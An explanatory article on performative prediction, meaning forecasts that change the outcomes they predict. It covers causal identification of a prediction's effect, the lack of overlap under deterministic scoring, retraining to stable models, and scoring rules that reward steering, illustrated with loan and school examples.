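# How a Predictor Can Identify the Effect of Its Own Predictions on Outcomes

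## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A performative prediction is a prediction whose release changes the data or outcomes it is about. The standard example is a bank that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying, and sets the interest rate accordingly. A high estimate leads to a higher rate, which makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that lower risk estimates would lead the bank to offer more cheap loans, and that some applicants who used to look risky would then repay them. It is therefore hard for the bank to tell how many defaults came from the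 applicants' circumstances and how many from its own estimates.

Some predictions instead help prevent the outcome they predict. Many US school districts run early-warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that staff can help the students whose chance is low. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that if a warning correctly identifies a student who was going to drop out, and the help works, the student graduates and the warning looks like a mistake. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experiments suggesting that these systems can reduce chronic absenteeism and course failure. Ordinary school records are weaker evidence. Wisconsin's education department ran a warning system from 2012 to 2023 that gave every student a probability of on-time graduation and a low, moderate or high risk label. According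 to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically collected data on what they did. When a high-risk student graduated, no one could tell from that student's record whether the warning had led to help or had been wrong.

### The early debate

Economists and sociologists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority sets off economic activity that alters the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. By contrast, he observed, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Grunberg and Modigliani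 (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied formally to Morgenstern, as did Herbert Simon the same year, in work on election forecasts that made no reference to prices and markets. They asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in the survey *Performative Prediction*. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ. R(0) cannot be below 0, and R(1) cannot be above 1. So if R is continuous, its graph must somewhere meet the diagonal line on which R(ŷ) = ŷ, and a forecaster who publishes the value at that point will be right.

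That argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. It also depends heavily on its assumptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who may randomise among predictions can efficiently find ones that agree with the outcomes they produce, even where outcomes jump abruptly as the prediction changes. All of this work, though, is about whether a forecaster can be right. The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues changed the setting in ways that matter for the bank. The older economics dealt with one central forecast of one aggregate number, whereas a machine-learning model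 makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and each prediction can change what that person does.

### The distribution map and outcome performativity

Supervised learning, which trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, assumes that the cases would look the same whichever model the bank used. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, a function D that gives, for each model f the bank might deploy, the resulting distribution of features and outcomes, D(f). In the basic version, this distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution.

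In their toy example, a feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + θX, where θ is a number the modeller picks, and the event then happens with probability 1/2 + μX + αθX. The feature's own influence is μ, and the strength of the performative effect is α. If μ and α are both 0.2, then for people with X = +1, a model with θ = 0.1 predicts 0.60, and the event happens 72% of the time. A model with θ = 0.4 predicts 0.90, and the event happens 78% of the time. The people and their features are the same in both cases, so the six-point difference comes entirely from the choice of model.

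In general, a distribution map can take almost any form. Even the features may change, for instance when applicants change their payment habits to suit the scoring formula. Kim and Perdomo therefore single out a more manageable case, outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. School warnings fit this case well, since a warning may change whether a student graduates but cannot change last year's test scores. The bank's scoring fits to the extent that applicants' incomes and credit histories are already on file when the bank scores them.

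Outcome performativity also requires that each person's outcome depend on that person's own prediction and nobody else's. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) observes that real schools violate this. Staff time is limited, so helping one student may leave less time for another. Statisticians call it interference when one person's prediction affects another person's outcome, and the simple version of the theory leaves it out.

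### What it means to set a prediction

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues represent outcome performativity with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The variables are the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. An arrow runs from X to Ŷ because the model computes its prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y because income and debts affect repayment at any interest rate. The performative arrow runs from Ŷ to Y, since the bank's prediction affects repayment through the interest rate. Ordinary supervised learning omits this arrow.

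The arrows missing from the diagram are also assumptions. No arrow leads from Ŷ to X, so the prediction does not change the features. The only path from the model f to Y goes through Ŷ, so two models that give an applicant the same score have the same consequences for that applicant. No unrecorded variable has arrows to both Ŷ and Y. A loan officer who lowers some scores after a reassuring phone call would break this assumption, because what the officer heard bears on both the score and repayment.

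Suppose a bank's model could give a loan applicant a default risk of 10%, which leads to a low interest rate, or 30%, which leads to a high one. What the applicant would do in each case is called a potential outcome, and there is one for every prediction the bank could have issued. The performative effect on this applicant is the difference between the two potential outcomes. The bank makes the loan once, so it sees only one of them. Because nobody can observe an individual effect directly, researchers work with averages over people who share the same features.

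Comparing average outcomes can confuse the effect of a score with the effect of the features that produced it, and the do-notation of causal inference distinguishes the two. Let Y = 1 stand for default and Y = 0 for repayment, so that the expected value E[Y] is a default rate. The expression E[Y | Ŷ = 0.3] is the default rate among applicants whom the model scored at 0.3. They received that score because of features such as low income or heavy debts, and they would default more often than others at any interest rate. The expression E[Y | do(Ŷ = 0.3)] is the default rate that would follow if someone set everyone's score to 0.3, whatever their features. On the diagram, the do-operation erases the arrow from X to Ŷ and keeps the other two. A bank that compares high scorers with low scorers is estimating the first expression, and it will wrongly attribute the effect of poverty to the scores.

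The quantity that the bank needs combines the override with the applicant's features:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

M(x, ŷ) is the expected outcome of a person with features x if the prediction is set to ŷ. For such people, the performative effect of issuing ŷ rather than ŷ′ is M(x, ŷ) − M(x, ŷ′). In the toy example, M(x, ŷ) = 1/2 + μx + α(ŷ − 1/2), so raising the prediction by 0.3 raises the probability of the event by 0.3α, which gives the six points found above.

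M is useful because it stays fixed when the bank changes its model, whereas the relation between features and outcomes alone can shift. Under a model f that gives each set of features one score, the average outcome of people with features x is M(x, f(x)), which changes with f(x). Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that a bank that knows M can calculate the expected default rate under a new model before any applicant has paid a different interest rate. The bank computes the score the new model would give each applicant, puts that score into M and averages the results.

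Suppose the current model gives a certain kind of applicant a score of 0.30, and 28% of them default. A proposed model would give them 0.10, which looks 18 points too low when judged against past records. But suppose M(x, 0.10) = 0.18, because a lower score gets them cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. Then the new score is only 8 points too low, and ten fewer applicants in every hundred default. The 18% has to come from M, because the past records only show how often these applicants default when they are scored 0.30.

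Kim and Perdomo add that the same function, M, serves whatever purpose the predictor has. They consider outcomes that either happen or do not, so M is a probability. For each x, a bank that wants accurate scores would choose the ŷ with the smallest expected error given M, while a bank that wants few defaults would choose the ŷ with the lowest M(x, ŷ), whether or not that score is accurate. These aims can require very different scores, but a bank that knows M can work out both without retraining. However, M may be extremely complicated, and its existence does not guarantee that anyone can learn it.

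Data can reveal M only if M is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out what they are, however many times the sum is measured. With the added assumption that one number is four times the other, they must be eight and two. For the bank, M is identifiable if every function that satisfies the assumptions and agrees with M on the combinations of features and scores in the data also agrees with M on all other combinations. Otherwise, two functions could fit the bank's files equally well but support opposite decisions about a new model. M is usually not identifiable from the files of a bank that scores everyone by a fixed formula.

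### Accuracy, effect, and the size of the effect

There are three separate questions about the bank's scores: whether they are accurate, whether they affect defaults, and how large the effect is and for whom. Answering one does little to answer the others. Suppose two groups of applicants all receive a score of 30%, and 30% of each group defaults. In the first group, 30% would have defaulted even at the low rate. In the second, only 12% would have. The scores are equally accurate for both groups, and the bank's files on the two could look identical, but the scores had no effect on defaults in the first group and caused 18 defaults per hundred borrowers in the second.

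Merton made this point in 1948 when he remarked that the prophet of a bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. Perdomo gives a mathematical version. Suppose an event's probability is always within one percentage point of the forecast: one point above for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below for anything higher. The forecaster then has nearly total influence, since a forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time. But if the forecaster picks at random between 50% and slightly more, the forecasts will match the observed frequency almost perfectly, and anyone who checks them against the data may well conclude that the forecaster has no influence. These calibrated forecasts are also useless for predicting which cases will go which way, although a forecast of 0% or 100% would have been right 99 times in a hundred.

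Poor accuracy doesn't show whether a prediction changed the outcome either. If a school's dropout warning doesn't come true, the warning may have prevented the dropout, or the model may have been bad. Higher accuracy also doesn't by itself make the people concerned better off. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a simulation, built on a breast cancer dataset, in which adding the issued prediction as a model input made forecasts far more accurate in some regions of the data. The paper warns against treating this as a solution. It gives the example of palliative care, where the goal is to improve the patient's quality of life, and a model can forecast a bad outcome perfectly without helping to prevent it.

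Evaluators mostly check accuracy. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) cites a review of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between January 2015 and December 2020. Most of the evaluations took place before deployment, when there was no response to the predictions to observe, and hardly any took place after. The paper measures a new model's effect by comparing outcomes under it with the average outcome under the previous model. This is a sensible way for a hospital to decide whether to keep an upgrade, but the average difference can be close to zero even when some patients gain and others lose.

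The size of an effect also depends on which two predictions one compares, and on the applicant. Suppose the bank charges one rate for scores below 15% and a higher rate above. Raising an applicant's score from 14% to 16% then raises the rate, but raising it from 12% to 14% does not. An applicant with large savings may repay at either rate, while one who is already short of money may repay only at the lower rate. If the bank learns only that its scores raise defaults on average, it still does not know whose rate to lower.

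## Why past records usually cannot show what a prediction caused

A bank usually cannot learn M from its own files, even if they cover years of loans. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that if the bank never recorded its scores, a model trained on the files becomes inaccurate once the bank changes how it scores people. They also proved that if the bank recorded its scores but computed every one from the applicant's features by a fixed formula, the files still do not determine how much the scores affect outcomes.

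A small example illustrates both results. Let x measure how heavy a borrower's debts are compared with the average, and let Y measure how far the borrower falls behind on payments, again compared with the average, so that both can be negative. The score ŷ is the bank's prediction of Y, and a higher score brings a higher interest rate. Suppose that in truth

Y = 0.5x + 0.3ŷ

plus random variation that averages zero. The strength of the performative effect, α, is therefore 0.3, but the bank does not know this. Its deployed model is f(x) = x, which gives every borrower a score equal to x. The average outcome in its files is then 0.5x + 0.3x = 0.8x.

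### When nobody recorded the scores

If the files contain only x and Y, ordinary supervised learning will learn to predict 0.8x. This describes the past accurately, but 0.3 of the 0.8 came from the scores and will change when the scores do. Suppose the bank deploys f(x) = 0.5x, which halves every score and brings interest rates closer together. The average outcome becomes 0.5x + 0.15x = 0.65x, while the model trained on the old files still predicts 0.8x. For a borrower with x = 2, that model predicts 1.6, but the true average is 1.3.

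Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the resulting increase in average loss the extrapolation loss. Their Proposition 1 gives its size when the outcome is some function of the features plus αŷ, the old and new models are both deterministic, and the learner can represent the relation in the old data exactly. Under those conditions,

c · α² · E[(f_new(X) − f_old(X))²] ≤ extrapolation loss ≤ C · α² · E[(f_new(X) − f_old(X))²]

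where c and C are positive constants that depend only on how sharply the loss function curves. For squared loss both constants equal 1, so the extrapolation loss is exactly α² times the mean squared difference between the new and old predictions. If the bank scales x so that E[x²] = 1, the mean squared difference between x and 0.5x is 0.25. Multiplying by α² = 0.09 gives an extrapolation loss of 0.0225.

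In the proof, the best model of the old files predicts the features' own contribution plus α·f_old(x), while the average outcome under the new model is that same contribution plus α·f_new(x). The features' contribution cancels, leaving an error of α(f_old(x) − f_new(x)), which squared loss then squares. The published proof assumes that outcomes have no random variation. Under squared loss, including random variation would not change the result, provided it is equally large before and after the change, because it would add the same amount to both losses.

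The lower bound is discouraging because the bank incurs this loss even with the best possible model of its files. Small updates cause little loss, though, since changing the scores by a tenth as much makes the loss a hundredth as large. The loss is zero only if α is zero or the new model gives everyone the same score as the old one.

A bank that never changes its scores may therefore see no sign of a problem. In the example, if the bank deployed f(x) = (5/7)x, average outcomes would be exactly (5/7)x, and retraining on them would produce the same model.

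### When the scores follow a fixed formula

The obvious remedy is to record the scores and train an outcome model, which predicts Y from x and ŷ together. If it recovered the weights 0.5 and 0.3, the bank could put in the scores from any new model and read off the consequences. But in the bank's files ŷ equals x for every borrower. An outcome model of the form ax + bŷ therefore reduces to (a + b)x, and it fits the files equally well whenever a and b add up to 0.8. The candidates disagree only once the bank deploys f(x) = 0.5x:

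| Weight on x | Weight on ŷ | Prediction for the old files | Forecast under f(x) = 0.5x | Added loss from the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8x | 0.8x | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 (the truth) | 0.8x | 0.65x | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8x | 0.6x | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8x | 0.4x | 0.0625 |

Even if the bank rules out negative weights, its forecast could be anything from 0.4x to 0.8x. In one of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' simulations on Census data, the outcome model put all the weight on the score. In the bank's case, such a model does worse than one that ignores the scores, so adding the recorded score as an input can increase the error.

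Proposition 3 of the same paper generalises the example. If the outcome depends on the prediction at all, and more than one prediction is possible, then M is not identifiable from data collected under a deterministic model. The proof constructs a rival to M,

h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)),

which disregards the score it receives and works out the old score from the features instead. In the files, every score is the old score, so h and M agree on every record. If the bank then gives someone a different score, one that would change the outcome, M gives the right average and h does not. The top row of the table is this rival in the linear case.

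This argument allows M to have any form. Under some restrictions on M, the bank can identify the effect of its scores even if a fixed formula produces them, for instance when the score jumps at a cutoff and everything else varies smoothly. The bank's conclusion then depends on whether the restriction holds.

The bank's files lack overlap, the condition that people with the same features could have received each of the predictions being compared. To learn what happens to borrowers with x = 1 when their score is 0.5 rather than 1, the bank would need some of them to have each score, but it has given them all a score of 1. A real bank uses many features, and many of its borrowers share a score despite having different features. Comparing those borrowers shows how features matter at a given score. To measure the effect of the score itself, the bank needs people with the same features and different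 scores, which a fixed formula never produces.

Overlap can also be partial. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes past decisions that varied but never included some options from past decisions that did not vary at all. A lender that randomly charged similar applicants 10% or 12%, but never 20%, could still compare the first two rates. If it had set rates by a fixed formula, it could not compare any two rates.

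The same gap causes a standard method of evaluating a new policy from old records to fail. The analyst weights each past decision by the probability that the new policy would make it, divided by the probability that the old policy would. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can list three items in six orders but always uses the same one. A new policy would use that order one time in ten, so each past decision gets a weight of 0.1. The old policy never uses the other five orders, so their weights would require dividing by zero. The usual estimator in effect treats those orders as producing no reward, which makes the new policy look worse than it is.

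This situation is common. Tanaka and colleagues note that large industrial systems often use deterministic policies because randomising over a huge set of options is inefficient and risky. Hospitals try to prevent readmissions with measures such as phone calls after discharge. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that a fixed threshold often determines who receives a real-world intervention, so this kind of weighting cannot be used.

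### Why more data or a better algorithm does not help

Ten times as many loans would let the bank estimate the figure 0.8 more precisely, but would not help it work out how much of that figure comes from debts and how much from scores. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes weighting under a deterministic policy as "unidentified rather than merely noisy". More records reduce noise, but here each new record repeats the same combination of features and score. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) make the same point about news sites in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. A site cannot learn that a group of readers prefers sport to politics unless it sometimes shows them both, however much data it has on how they responded to politics articles.

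A more flexible algorithm does not help either. A neural network can represent every row of the table, along with countless curved relations that also fit the files, so it adds possible explanations without ruling any out. Testing on loans that the bank set aside during training cannot rule any out either, because those loans come from the same period and were scored with the same formula, so all the rows predict them equally well. An outcome model could therefore get excellent test results and still be badly wrong about the effect of the bank's scores.

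The software will still return an answer, so the problem is easy to miss. Many algorithms break ties by choosing the weights whose squares have the smallest sum. In the example they would return 0.4 and 0.4, and the bank would conclude that raising a score by one point raises Y by 0.4. If the bank had stored its scores on a scale ten times as large, the same algorithm applied to the same loans would nearly double that estimate, to about 0.79 per original point, and attribute almost nothing to the borrowers' debts.

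Analysts who find poor overlap often drop the people who have no good comparison. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population the answer describes, so the answer is of little use to someone asking about the people who were dropped. If a fixed formula sets the scores, analysts would have to drop every borrower, because borrowers with the same features always get the same score.

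### Comparing people with high and low scores

Comparing borrowers directly, without the modelling, again confuses the effect of a score with the effect of the features behind it. In the example, borrowers with a score of 1 fall behind by 0.8 more on average than borrowers with a score of 0, but the scores cause only 0.3 of that gap. *Actions Have Consequences* makes the same objection to the naive statistical test for performativity, which checks whether outcomes differ between people for whom an existing model or expert made different predictions.

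Comparing people with high and low scores can even give the wrong direction for a prediction's effect. Suppose a high score brings help, as a school's dropout warning should, and outcomes follow Y = 0.5x − 0.3ŷ, where a higher Y is again worse. If f(x) = x, then ŷ = x and the average outcome is 0.2x. People with high scores do worse than people with low scores, so the warnings look harmful, although each one improves the recipient's outcome.

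This problem is severe in lenders' ordinary records. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a South African lender that set returning clients' interest rates by whether it classed them as low, medium or high risk. The normal rates on its four-month loans ran from 7.75% to 11.75% a month, and three-quarters of clients were in the high-risk category, which had the highest rate. If clients at 11.75% defaulted more often than those at 7.75%, the difference could come from the rate, from whatever put them in the high-risk category, or from both.

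Karlan and Zinman raise a further difficulty. A high rate may make repayment harder or less worthwhile, but it may also deter the more reliable applicants from borrowing, and records of completed loans mix these two effects. They would be mixed even if the lender had set a single rate for each applicant at random, because applicants would still choose whether to accept it.

Sometimes the files contain two borrowers with identical recorded features and different interest rates. The bank can treat this as useful overlap only if the rates differed for reasons unrelated to repayment. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025), a paper on personal loans, notes that lending platforms set credit limits, rates and loan terms partly according to characteristics that the data capture incompletely or not at all. For example, a loan officer might lower a rate after a reassuring phone call. Deliberate randomisation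 is therefore the surest source of overlap.

### What the bank has to record

Estimating a prediction's effect requires knowing who received it, so the scores need to be recorded, even though recording them does not create overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues complain that benchmark datasets, the public data researchers use to test their methods, hardly ever include the predictions in force when the data were collected. A bank could recompute its missing scores if it had kept every version of its model and each applicant's features as they were when the applicant was scored, but probably not if it lacked either.

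Agarwal and colleagues, who built a general decision-making service at Microsoft, log the context, the action, the outcome, and the probability with which the system chose that action. For the bank, these would be the features, the score, the repayment record, and the probability of issuing that score to that applicant. Under a fixed formula the probability is always 1, so an analyst can see from the log that there is no overlap. If the bank starts to randomise, it can use the recorded probabilities to weight the outcomes correctly.

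These records are easy to get wrong. At MSN, Microsoft's news site, separate processes could update information about readers, so the features available for training might differ from those the system had used to make its choice. A similar mismatch could be serious in lending. If the file lists a borrower's current debts instead of the debts at the time of application, some of them may result from the high interest rate, and the outcome model will treat part of the score's effect as a cause of the score. The log therefore needs a copy of the features as they were at the moment of scoring.

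MSN's editors also sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues report that typical systems then record only the override. A bank should keep both the model's score and the rate the loan officer finally charged, preferably with the officer's reason. It also needs to keep applications that never became loans. Karlan and Zinman's lender rejected half of its new applicants, and records that begin when a contract is signed would omit them, along with anyone who declined a loan because the rate was too high.

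Outcomes also need to be measured after the same delay. On a news site, clicks on sensational headlines arrive quickly and can make those articles look better than they are, so Agarwal and colleagues' service waits the same length of time for every outcome before releasing the data for training. A bank could likewise compare borrowers only after the same number of months, since a default in the third month is recorded long before a full repayment.

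European law will soon require some of this record-keeping. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and that the rules for such stand-alone systems apply from 2 December 2027. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists detecting emerging risks among the purposes of those logs. A lender that designed its logs for that purpose could easily leave out the probability of each score, or the scores that its loan officers overrode.

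## Anticipating a response versus adjusting after it

A bank that cannot learn M from its files can still account for the effects of its scores. The usual way is to retrain. The bank deploys a model, waits for borrowers to repay or default, fits a new model to the results and deploys that. Retraining adjusts the model to the realised response, the change in outcomes the bank observes after deployment. The bank can instead choose a model by its anticipated response, the change in outcomes it expects before deployment. Unlike retraining, this requires knowing M or having a good guess at it.

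### Retraining until the forecast comes true

Suppose the bank cannot tell its applicants apart, so it gives them all the same score ŷ, and each borrower's probability of default is 0.2 + 0.5ŷ. The bank does not know this formula. It starts with a score of 0.2 and sees 30% of borrowers default, so it raises the score to 0.3. Now 35% default, so it raises the score to 0.35, then to 0.375, and so on. The scores settle at 0.4, where the forecast is right because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

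The bank now has a stable model, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces doesn't change it. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that follow its deployment, and Risk(θ, D) its average loss on data D. A model θ* is stable if no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)). The bank can check this without knowing M by fitting the best model it can to its current loans and seeing whether that model has a lower loss on them than the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces contain no evidence against it.

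Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that changing the parameters by an amount r moves the data by at most εr. Movement here means the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the cases in one dataset must shift to turn it into the other. The number γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upward as the parameters change, and β is the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a data point moves.

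To see why, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after the bank deploys θ, and compare two starting models, θ and φ. Since G(φ) is the best fit to D(φ), the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero on those data. The data D(θ) differ from D(φ) by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so on D(θ) the slope at the same point is at most βε‖θ − φ‖. The loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so a point with a slope that small lies within that amount divided by γ of the best fit to D(θ), which is G(θ). Therefore

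‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by εβ/γ or less. In the bank's example, squared loss makes γ and β both 2, and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model at 0.4 halves with each round, from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025.

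When the response is stronger, there may be several stable forecasts, and the forecaster's starting point determines which one it reaches. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's response function, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate if published. A newspaper that started at 50% and kept retraining would end up at 10%, while one that started at 70% would end up at 90%. Both would have excellent records and no reason to suspect that the other forecast was possible.

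### What an exactly right forecast leaves open

Once the lender's score has settled at 0.4, 40% of borrowers with that score default. The lender's records would look the same if scores had no effect and 40% of borrowers defaulted regardless. The records also fit every formula b + αŷ for the default rate in which b = 0.4(1 − α). Cutting the scores to 0 would leave defaults at 40% if scores had no effect, but would halve them to 20% under the true formula.

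The bank therefore has a perfectly accurate forecast but cannot tell whether the forecast is causing defaults. Because the forecast is accurate, the bank also stops trying other scores. The earlier rounds contain some evidence, since defaults rose from 30% to 35% when the score went from 0.2 to 0.3, which implies a slope of 0.5 if nothing else changed. A bank that keeps only the latest round of data loses this evidence.

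### The performative optimum

To test whether a deployed model is stable, a bank compares every candidate on the data that the deployed model produced. A bank that anticipates the response can instead evaluate each candidate on the data that candidate would produce if deployed. A model's average loss on the data it would produce is its performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), and the model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum.

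In the example, let M = 0.2 + 0.5ŷ be the default probability. The expected squared error of the score is

M(1 − M) + (M − ŷ)² = 0.2 + 0.1ŷ.

The term M(1 − M) measures how unpredictable an individual default is, and (M − ŷ)² measures how far the score is from the true default rate.

| Score ŷ | Default rate M | M(1 − M) | (M − ŷ)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
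| 0.2 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 (stable) | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The stable score has an error of 0.24. A score of 0 has an error of only 0.20, even though it wrongly implies that nobody will default, when a fifth of borrowers do. It is the performative optimum because it makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they are. The whole gain here comes from steering. On the loans made at a score of 0.4, a score of 0 would have an error of 0.40, so anyone who judged by those loans would reject the optimum.

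In this case the most accurate strategy also happens to help borrowers. Suppose instead that the default probability were 0.4 + 0.5ŷ. The stable score would be 0.8, and the expected squared error would be 0.4 − 0.3ŷ, which is lowest at a score of 1. A bank that anticipated the response and cared only about squared error would tell all borrowers that they were certain to default, and 90% of them would. A score of 0 would reduce defaults to 40%, but the expected squared error would be four times as large.

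### Paying forecasters for accuracy

The same problem arises when someone pays a forecaster by results. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. Negative squared error is one example. Oesterheld and colleagues studied what happens when the report does affect the outcome, with both human experts and AI systems in mind. They proved that, for a broad class of smooth response functions, a forecast that comes true almost never earns the highest expected score unless it lies at the edge of the range.

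The table shows why. At a score of 0.4, a small change in the forecast barely changes (M − ŷ)², because a small error becomes tiny when squared, but it noticeably changes M(1 − M). A forecaster who lowers the forecast slightly therefore gains more from the easier prediction than they lose from the error. Under squared error with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring report can be wrong by as much as half the slope of the response. In the bank's case, that limit is 25 percentage points, and the best report, 0, is wrong by 20. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

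For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a forecast that comes true, if the strength of the response has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might gain millions of dollars for being right near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that every two-outcome rule this precise has this defect, and that no proper rule can be this precise with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

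In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) remove the incentive by estimating M(1 − M) and subtracting it from the loss. In the bank's example, this leaves (0.2 − 0.5ŷ)², which is zero only at ŷ = 0.4. The estimate requires several outcomes under the same forecast, since a default rate cannot be estimated from a single loan. The forecaster no longer gains by steering outcomes, but the bank returns to the stable score, where 40% of borrowers default, and it has no evidence of how many would default at another score.

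### Accuracy whatever the mechanism

Retraining can fail if outcomes jump at a cutoff. Suppose a school helps a student only when the student's forecast probability of graduating is at most one-half, and the student graduates with help but not without it. A forecast of 0 leads to graduation, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. The student then gets no help and drops out, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0. Perdomo and colleagues used an example of this form to show that forecasts can alternate forever and that a stable model need not exist. Even without jumps, finding a stable model can be infeasible. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that is believed to have no fast algorithm.

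Randomising among models avoids both problems, and Perdomo used it to guarantee accurate forecasts under outcome performativity. The proof draws on online forecasting, in which an algorithm handles one case at a time and must stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to a forecast can do no more damage than such an opponent, so the guarantee holds however they react.

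One suitable algorithm, K29, sets each score using its past errors. For each new applicant and each candidate score, it adds up those errors (outcome minus score), giving more weight to past applicants and scores that resemble the present ones. It issues a score at which this total is zero. If the total is still positive at a score of 1, past scores in similar cases were too low, and it issues 1. If the total is already negative at 0, it issues 0. Whatever the applicant then does, the new error cannot reinforce the accumulated ones. After n applicants, the bank has n slightly different scoring rules, one from each step, and it scores each later applicant with a rule picked at random. The resulting scores match outcomes on average in every group the bank listed beforehand, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

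Perdomo also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass a suitable set of these checks are also stable, so they share the weaknesses of stable models. In Perdomo's example of a forecaster with nearly total influence, the calibrated forecasts have the highest possible squared error, about 0.25, while the lowest possible is 0.01.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to cases in which features respond too. They consider mixtures, in which the predictor picks a model at random from a set. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the combined data that its members produce. In the school example, the mixture could consist of forecasts of one-half and just above one-half. Half the students would then graduate, and no single forecast would do better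 on those data than one-half. The paper proves that any "no-regret" learning algorithm leads to a stable mixture under any distribution map. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. One such algorithm retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. In the school example, its forecasts start at 0 and 1, then approach one-half.

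This approach may require a great many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, published by the same two researchers in September 2026, gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's new method finds a mixture within δ of stability after about d · log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters in the model. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore about doubles the number of deployments, whereas under the earlier method's general guarantee for convex losses it would multiply that number by ten thousand.

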